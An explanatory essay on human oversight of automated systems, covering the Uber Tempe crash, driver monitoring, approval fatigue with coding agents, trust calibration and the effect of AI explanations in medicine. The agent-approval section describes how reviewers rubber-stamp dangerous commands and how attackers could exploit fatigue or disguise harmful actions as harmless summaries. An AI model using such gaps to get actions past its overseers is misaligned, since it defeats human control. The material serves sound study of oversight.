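The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber should have expected this situation, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operator training covered jaywalkers.

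Uber had introduced the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would slow the car gradually and sound an alarm, which is why the alarm came a fifth of a second before impact. The operator could respond to an alarm that left her enough time. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

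The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. This operator had about one second. At that point the car was roughly 60 feet from the woman and needed about 67 feet to stop, so even instant full braking could only have reduced the speed of the impact.

While the car was moving, the operator had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

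The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But streaming a show is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander, as the NTSB acknowledged. A decline in vigilance during the trip doesn't explain her behaviour well either, because her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came more than 20 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, so she may have become complacent over many uneventful trips. To find out, investigators would need to know how closely she had watched the road on her first trips.

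Uber had cameras facing its operators, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at the company had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked videos only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number may have been much higher.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had logged unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator had to log them on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. A colleague in the next seat might have spotted the woman or told the operator to put the phone away. But according to the 2010 review, automation bias can affect teams too, so a second person may also miss a hazard.

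Uber's system also automatically switched off Volvo's standard collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with these functions switched on. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking, which works even if the operator never looks up, started at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the result. A standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

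The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's safety functions on and put a second person back in the car. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

### Monitoring the driver

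Uber also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. A chime set to three seconds would have sounded about three seconds before the Tempe crash, perhaps just early enough. The operator had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes, so she and her supervisor would have had earlier warnings too. She might have heeded them or got used to them.

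Ordinary drivers have a similar job when a car steers and controls its own speed but they must still watch the road. The NTSB had found driver inattention and over-reliance on automation in two earlier crashes of this kind, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and one in Culver City, California, in January 2018. After Williston, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect whether drivers are engaged.

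In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot. It had identified 211 crashes in which the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Tesla had already added warnings to about two million cars through a software recall, but further crashes led NHTSA to open a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. These counts show that many drivers failed to respond when they had time, but comparable mileage figures would be needed to tell whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it.

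In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems, including how well they monitored drivers. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Since July 2026, the EU has required every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Unlike a steering-wheel sensor, a camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but neither can detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

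### Approving the actions of software agents

A software agent carries out a task in steps, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before some of these steps and wait for an answer, so the user can take as long as they like to respond. But users may get so many requests that they stop reading them, which developers and researchers call approval fatigue. A developer who took 20 seconds to review each of 200 requests a day would spend more than an hour on approvals.

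Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests to take individual actions, up from 93% in earlier Anthropic data reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. This suggests that people do read the plans, although they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because they have found a danger.

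A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. The same data are more direct evidence that people want to avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

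Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but weaker evidence that repetition makes them do so. Each tester saw only one such command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Unless Anthropic randomized when the command appeared, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests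 with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

Reports of real incidents suggest that the content of permission requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had allowed actions without being asked each time, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. A request typically showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", for instance, permits whatever the script contains, and reading that line closely would not reveal a danger inside the script.

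A request can also look harmless unless the user remembers what they approved earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an approval screen that shows the combined consequences of linked actions.

Attackers may try to exploit reviewers by causing approval fatigue or by showing them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates both kinds of attack.

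People who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent in other ways. Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That could be a better use of their attention if they notice problems in time.

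Failures are harder to notice when people divide their attention. In the 1993 flight experiment, people caught failures reliably when monitoring was their only task, but became complacent when they had other work. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. Some software faults also have few outward signs. Participants in the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often decided whether to check a coding agent's work by seeing whether the program appeared to function. They said failures prompted them to resume active checking, but a program with a security hole may appear to work perfectly.

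Checking everything isn't a satisfying alternative. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Time, alarms and reversibility

The flight simulator, the Tempe car and the coding agent make different demands on the person's attention.

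| | Flight simulator | Tempe test car | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 10 seconds for a gauge | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator | Unlimited while the agent waits for approval |
| Alarms or requests | One about every 43 seconds | None for 19 minutes, then one 0.2 seconds before impact | Dozens or hundreds a day |
| Can the result be undone? | Yes, nothing real is at stake | No | Usually |

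Unlike the car's operator, who needed an earlier alarm, the agent's user needs fewer requests and more reason to read each one. The agent could ask only about actions that nobody can undo. These made up about 0.8% of agents' actions in an Anthropic study from February 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). If the same share applied to permission requests, the developer who gets 200 a day would get one or two.

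The software would then have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the user would never see the ones it misjudged. Reversibility also has a time limit. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup only if they notice it is gone before the backup expires.

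## How trust forms and why it departs from reliability

Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent more often let it act without asking for permission than new users do, probably because they have come to trust it. Whether that trust is deserved depends on how reliable the agent is at the particular jobs they give it, and they may know less about its reliability than they think.

According to Lee and See, people form beliefs about a system from experience and from what others tell them. These beliefs lead to trust, and trust leads people to intend to rely on the system. They then do so unless something such as lack of time prevents them. Someone who reasons sensibly from what they have seen can therefore still misplace their trust, because their beliefs about the system can be wrong.

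### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust. *Performance* is what the system does, including its record so far. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses a tool that warns about dangerous drug combinations. Its warnings have been right for months, which is information about its performance. She also knows that it looks up each pair of drugs in a list updated every quarter, so she can work out that it will miss a drug approved last week, although its record doesn't show this. She doesn't rely on it for a newborn because she knows its makers designed it for adults. A colleague who knows only the tool's record would trust it just as much for the new drug and the newborn as for any other case.

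Lee and See argue that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of these bases and can be quite stable when it rests on several. The pharmacist can explain why the tool missed a new drug and go on trusting it for older ones. Her colleague knows only the tool's record, which now includes an unexplained failure. Users of a language model are often in the colleague's position because they can't follow how it produced an answer.

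People also trust or distrust a system to some degree before they have seen it do anything. This initial attitude comes from their experience with similar systems, their colleagues' opinions and their temperament. Temperament matters most at the beginning, when there is little else to go on. Trusting people may still monitor a system well. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the failures of a system with constant reliability, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say that this needs further study.

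### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Poor *calibration*, in Lee and See's narrower use of the word, means that someone trusts a system more or less than its capabilities warrant. Poor *resolution* means that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. In the heart-sound experiment, an extreme example, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, but participants' trust ratings fell by only about a tenth.

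Trust has poor *specificity* when people don't adjust it to the particular function or moment. Someone may trust a whole product when only some of its functions work well (low functional specificity), or trust it just as much on days when it works badly (low temporal specificity).

A person can have the right average level of trust in a system and still be badly wrong about the cases that matter. Suppose a system is right on 98% of 900 routine cases and 68% of 100 hard ones. It makes 18 errors on the routine cases and 32 on the hard ones, so it is right on 95% of all 1,000 cases. A user who expects it to be right 95% of the time on both kinds of case under-trusts it by three points on routine cases and over-trusts it by 27 points on hard ones. Weighted by the number of cases, the two mistakes cancel out, so comparing average trust with average reliability would show a perfect match.

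The mismatch affects where the user looks for errors. If she has time to double-check 100 cases and sees no reason to prefer some over others, she will choose at random, and her selection will include about five of the 50 errors. If she checked the 100 hard cases instead, it would include 32. The 95% figure also holds only for this mix of cases. At a specialist clinic where half the cases are hard, the same system would be right 83% of the time, and a user who moved there with her trust unchanged would overestimate even its average accuracy.

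### How much one error should change trust

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a user should learn from each output. Suppose she starts with no idea how reliable a system is and considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After c correct outputs and f errors, the reliability she should expect is

expected reliability = (c + 1) / (c + f + 2)

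After 50 correct outputs and no errors, the system's estimated reliability is 51/52, or 98.1%. One error lowers it to 51/53, or 96.2%. The system would then need another 51 correct outputs to return to 98.1%. A single error should therefore lower the user's trust by only about two percentage points, but the loss should take a long time to repair.

Under this rule, the order of events does not affect the final estimate. If the error comes first, expected reliability falls from 50% to 33%, but 50 correct outputs then raise it to the same 96.2%.

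A run of correct outputs is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. After 50 correct outputs, there is a 7% chance that the system's true reliability is below 95%. The user has also learned much more about routine cases than about hard ones. If one case in ten is hard, the run included only about five hard cases, and a system that is right on 68% of hard cases would get all five right about 15% of the time.

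How far someone should move also depends on how sure they were at the start. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a more general version of the formula:

expected reliability = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the reliability the person expected at the start, and S is the number of observed outputs that expectation counts as. The uniform prior is the case where p₀ is 50% and S is 2. A user who expects 80% reliability with an S of 10 should lower her estimate to 72.7% after one error. If her expectation comes from a large published trial and S is 100, she should lower it only to 79.2%. A user who barely reacts to an error may therefore be stubborn, or she may have strong earlier evidence.

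### Sharp drops after visible errors

Real users depart from this rule. Their initial trust affects how they interpret later evidence, according to Lee and See, whereas the formula gives every output the same weight no matter when it comes. People can also react strongly to errors they see a machine make.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 people played business-school admissions officers. They predicted how real applicants had later ranked among their classmates, using eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 applicants, some saw how they did themselves, some saw both, and some neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

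People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen neither its results nor their own, 2.63 among those who had seen both, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, although those errors were larger than the model's. Choosing their own predictions cost them money, since the model's would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own earned $1.38.

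Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The result also held in a task where people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions rather than their own. But among people who had seen the model do better, the effect was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that tested it.

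Some of the lost confidence was probably justified. In the first study, the model missed an applicant's true position by an average of 23 percentile points, and participants who had never seen it work may have expected much better. Abandoning it was still a mistake, because the predictions they chose instead missed by an average of 27 points. A user who finds that a tool is less accurate than expected still needs to compare it with the alternative.

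*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and noted that they already rely on algorithms for tasks from web searches to choosing clothes. This is compatible with *Algorithm aversion*, despite its title. In that paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. Participants may have started with a favourable view of algorithms and lost it when they saw one make mistakes.

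Visible errors can damage trust in people too, even when the errors are corrected in time. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some of those an AI assistant caught the mistake. Every participant got a valid schedule in the end. Those who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, but they didn't trust the AI more for catching it. If patients react the same way, a clinic could lose some of their trust by letting them see its safety checks catch mistakes. But the study tested a single low-stakes interaction, and the participants had no independent way to judge the advice.

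### Inertia

The opposite failure is that trust doesn't change when it should. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each task had ten trials. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

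On average, these ratings changed about half as much as Bayes' rule would predict (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a full response). The data were closer to half of people responding fully and the rest not at all than to everyone moving halfway. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, and when it did, the slope was 0.949, almost a full response. The 0.949 slope probably overstates how responsive people were, because it leaves out every trial in which someone should have changed their rating but didn't.

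Someone who goes from 80% to 78% sure may not bother to move a slider, so an unchanged rating doesn't prove an unchanged belief. But being right from the start doesn't explain why some participants never moved it in all 30 trials. Their first ratings were off by an average of 29.5 points from the AI's actual accuracy, about the same as everyone else's (30.5). By the end of a task, the others had reduced their error to 21.1 points, while theirs was still 29.5, even though both groups had seen equally surprising feedback. In a related analysis, knowledge of AI did not predict whose ratings would stay flat over a whole task.

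Biswas and colleagues distinguish three failures that an average can hide, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a radiologist expects a fracture tool to be right 95% of the time, but a month of follow-up shows it was right 80% of the time.

- Her belief doesn't change. She reads the result and still expects 95%. More results of the same kind may not help, and a running total or a question that makes her think about them might.
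- Her belief changes too little. She now expects 92%. She has accepted the evidence but given it too little weight.
- Her belief changes but her behaviour does not. She now expects 80% and still signs off the tool's reports as before, perhaps because she has no time to do otherwise or doesn't know which reports to doubt.

The experiment provides much better evidence about the first two than about the third. Biswas and colleagues made only a descriptive comparison between changes in ratings and decisions to use the AI, and did not model how one affects the other. A hospital that wants to know which failure it has would need to record both what its staff expect of a tool and what they do with its output.

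### Why users often cannot learn reliability

Participants in these experiments learned the right answer after each case, but in many jobs people learn it much later or never. A patient with a missed fracture may go to a different hospital, so the doctor who missed it may not hear about it. A lawyer whose brief contains a false quotation may never discover the error if the other side doesn't check the quotation. Biswas and colleagues cite research by Lu and Yin showing that people who get little feedback on an AI's performance use rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on it too much or too little.

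Without feedback, an error that nobody notices looks like a success. Suppose the user in the earlier example notices half of the system's errors on routine cases and a quarter on hard cases, where errors are more difficult to see.

| | 900 routine cases | 100 hard cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Errors the user notices | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| True reliability | 98% | 68% | 95% |
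| Reliability as it appears to the user | 99% | 92% | 98.3% |

The system looks better than it is overall, and the 30-point difference between routine and hard cases appears to be only seven. The user could apply Bayes' rule perfectly to everything she saw and still over-trust the system by 24 points on hard cases. If she then checks less because the system looks reliable, she will notice fewer errors, and it will look even more reliable.

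*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a small study of students and academic staff in Germany, suggests how large such gaps might become. Participants worked on four mathematical problems, and those who used ChatGPT reported whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on the simplest problem to 47.8% on the most complex, where belief in the solutions exceeded performance by 34.6 percentage points. Participants were also less sure that they could prove those solutions than that the solutions were right. The final round had only 23 volunteers and no comparison group, so the figures illustrate the gap but are not estimates for other users.

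Even a careful record of past errors goes out of date when the system changes, and a provider can replace the model behind a product without changing what the user sees on screen. Suppose a user has seen 500 outputs, of which 475 were right (95%), and an update then lowers reliability to 85%. After another 100 outputs, 85 of them right, her overall record is 560 out of 600, or 93.3%. If she judges the system by that record, her estimate has fallen by less than two percentage points, although reliability has fallen by ten.

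She would notice sooner if she counted only recent outputs, but she would also sometimes see a decline that hadn't happened. A system that is still right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of making at least three errors in 20 outputs. If the provider announced the update, she would know when to start counting again. Updates can also improve a system, and a user who remembers its old mistakes will then trust it too little.

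### Experience with AI and reliance in national security

If experience gave people an accurate sense of how reliable AI is, those who knew more about AI should rely on it more appropriately. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised the source of the advice, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

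Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores had a predicted 20% chance of changing their answer. This rose to 25% at moderate scores and fell to 16% at the highest. They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. On this reading, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and experts have a more balanced view.

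The curve shows how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right, so the experts' 16% could mean better judgment or just less willingness to listen. A separate analysis gives some support to better judgment. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of AI-prompted changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But few people were at the top of the scale (only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly), and the researchers could not assign experience at random.

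In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and counted right and wrong advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were similar in age and had also attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
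| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second and third rows give shares of all trials analysed, including those where that mistake was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The last two rows, which combine advice from AI and human analysts, suggest that the cadets had better resolution in Lee and See's sense, because their reliance changed with information about the adviser's quality and the public's hardly did.

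Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison can't establish this. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, close to guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice.

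### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

The cadets and the public trusted AI almost equally but responded to wrong advice very differently, which raises the question of whether trust is the right thing to aim for. The traditional answer is yes. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes calibrated trust as the ideal outcome, in which the user neither misuses the system nor neglects it.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply the ideal of matching trust to reliability far beyond the problems it suits. The paper gives the example of a hiker at a fork in the path, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust matched the tool's reliability, but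 the tool had only assessed which path was shorter. Nothing in the exchange prompted the hiker to consider waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced.

Benk and Sokol say that trust calibration depends on three assumptions: that someone can establish whether the AI's output was correct, that the standard for judging it doesn't change, and that the goals and options are already settled. These assumptions hold for well-defined problems but can fail when a person is still working out what they want, especially if the AI influences their preferences and so changes the standard by which they would judge its advice. Benk and Sokol object to trust as a general-purpose goal, though they don't claim it is irrelevant. They would rather design systems that help people examine the decision itself.

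Other critics of trust measures still aim for good decisions about individual outputs, but want to measure those decisions directly. Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers should record, case by case, whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Of the 22 studies in their review that did this, 20 also collected subjective ratings.

Measuring reliance solves the problem the cadets illustrate, but it does not resolve Benk and Sokol's objection, because a researcher still has to know which advice was right. They make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic framework, which also requires an agreed measure of how good each outcome is.

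Some high-stakes work involves questions that have definite answers, even if they take time to find, such as whether a cited court case exists, whether a letter gives the correct dose or whether a scan shows a bleed. For these questions, the rate at which people accept wrong outputs is better evidence of safety than how much they trust the system. Trust is still worth measuring because it may be why they accept wrong outputs, and a reviewer who overestimates the system needs different help from one who has no time to check.

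Many high-stakes decisions also have a part with no correct answer to check against. A tool may correctly predict that an operation gives an 85-year-old patient the best chance of living another five years, and her surgeon may trust the prediction as much as is warranted and rely on it appropriately. If nobody had asked her whether she wanted the operation, measures of the surgeon's trust and reliance would not show it.

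## Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

When a question has a correct answer, developers often try to help users find it by adding information to the AI's output, such as reasons for the output, a confidence percentage or a coloured warning. To reduce over-reliance without creating under-reliance, this information must raise people's acceptance of correct outputs more than their acceptance of wrong ones.

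Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers on 1,000 scans and is wrong on 200 of them. The table compares the decisions a hypothetical reviewer makes when using each of three versions of the tool.

| | Answer only | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (0–100) | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Right outputs accepted | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 55% | 25% |
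| Sensitivity (d') | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Tool's errors missed | 80 | 110 | 50 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Scans wrong after review | 160 | 150 | 90 |

Both explanations raise trust by the same amount, so a trust questionnaire could not distinguish them. The persuasive one makes the reviewer more likely to accept both right and wrong outputs. Accuracy improves slightly, because this reviewer had been rejecting too many right answers, but the reviewer also accepts 30 more of the tool's errors. The persuasive explanation therefore does more harm than good if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

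Acceptance rates alone can mislead when a reviewer starts out very suspicious. Someone who accepts 50% of right outputs and 6% of wrong ones could move to 78% and 22% just by becoming less suspicious. Acceptance of right outputs would rise more than acceptance of wrong ones, but d', which measures how well the reviewer tells them apart, would still be about 1.5. Researchers therefore need to report d' as well.

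### Why explanations often fail

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about explanations. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the paper's law-school admission experiment.

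One reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a preprint of a study that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. Lay people in the study judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. When the AI was right, they followed explanations written by a language model more than heat maps or similar images, and this preference was clearest when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that lay people also found vague explanations more convincing. A vague explanation may contain little that a reader could recognise as false.

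Another reason is that a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an image classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. A language model then wrote reasons to fit that prediction, including that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, so a lay reader would find that reason plausible.

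The language model was explaining a prediction it had not made. This is common because many explanation methods use a second, simpler model or estimate after the prediction which inputs mattered most. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that such explanations often misrepresent what the original system computed, and that experts should test the system's outputs instead.

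Some explanations do help people catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze. In a simple maze, finding the exit takes about as long as checking an explanation, but in a hard one, checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for a route. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which suggests they were weighing the effort of checking against its benefit.

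An explanation needs to make the AI's output easier to check. Links from an AI-written discharge letter to the patient's record do this. A heat map on a head scan shows which area influenced the tool's result, but the radiologist must still decide whether the bright patch there is blood.

Researchers have more often measured whether clinicians like explanations than whether explanations make care safer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 of which reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the others found mixed results or no effect.

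### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the format of an explanation matters. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications.

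Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so these radiologists also received better advice.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
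|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five (first entry) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct. Seeing the reasoning may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice than seeing only a diagnosis did, but they followed wrong advice about as often. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot errors, but their data support this better when reasoning is compared with the list than with a diagnosis alone.

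Their attempts to allow for GPT-4's varying accuracy gave different results. Reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, though this comparison left out the cases where the format could have made the most difference. The 30% figure comes from only four cases, because GPT-4 was right on the other 16.

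The list of five possible diagnoses did badly even though it resembles the way doctors normally reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make a list seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was further down.

### Who can judge an explanation

The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 exam-style questions with no explanation, correct AI explanations, or plausible but misleading ones. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study*.

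| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the one the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students became more confident with either kind of explanation, including when they answered wrongly. Those who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a likely mistake.

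The questions seem to have been too hard for these students. If each had five options, guessing would get 20% of them right, and each wrong option would draw a quarter of the wrong guesses. The students without explanations scored almost exactly that. The other students may have had almost no evidence besides the explanation.

It is then puzzling that correct explanations helped so little. Students chose the promoted answer about 64% of the time when the explanation was misleading, but chose the right answer only 23% of the time when the explanation was correct. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option. If so, the experiment can't establish that false explanations do more harm than true ones do good. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the test conditions were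 artificial, unlike supervised clinical work.

The skin-cancer experiment is a better comparison because its 623 lay participants could do the task reasonably well without AI, with 69.7% accuracy. Each judged 12 images, and the AI was right on ten. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays and measured how much the AI's help changed their accuracy.

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
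|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the prediction alone, the language model's explanation added 4.8 points to the gain in accuracy when the AI was right and 6.5 points to the loss when it was wrong. It therefore raised acceptance of wrong outputs more than acceptance of right ones. Participants who saw the explanation still improved the most overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, the explanation would lower their overall accuracy.

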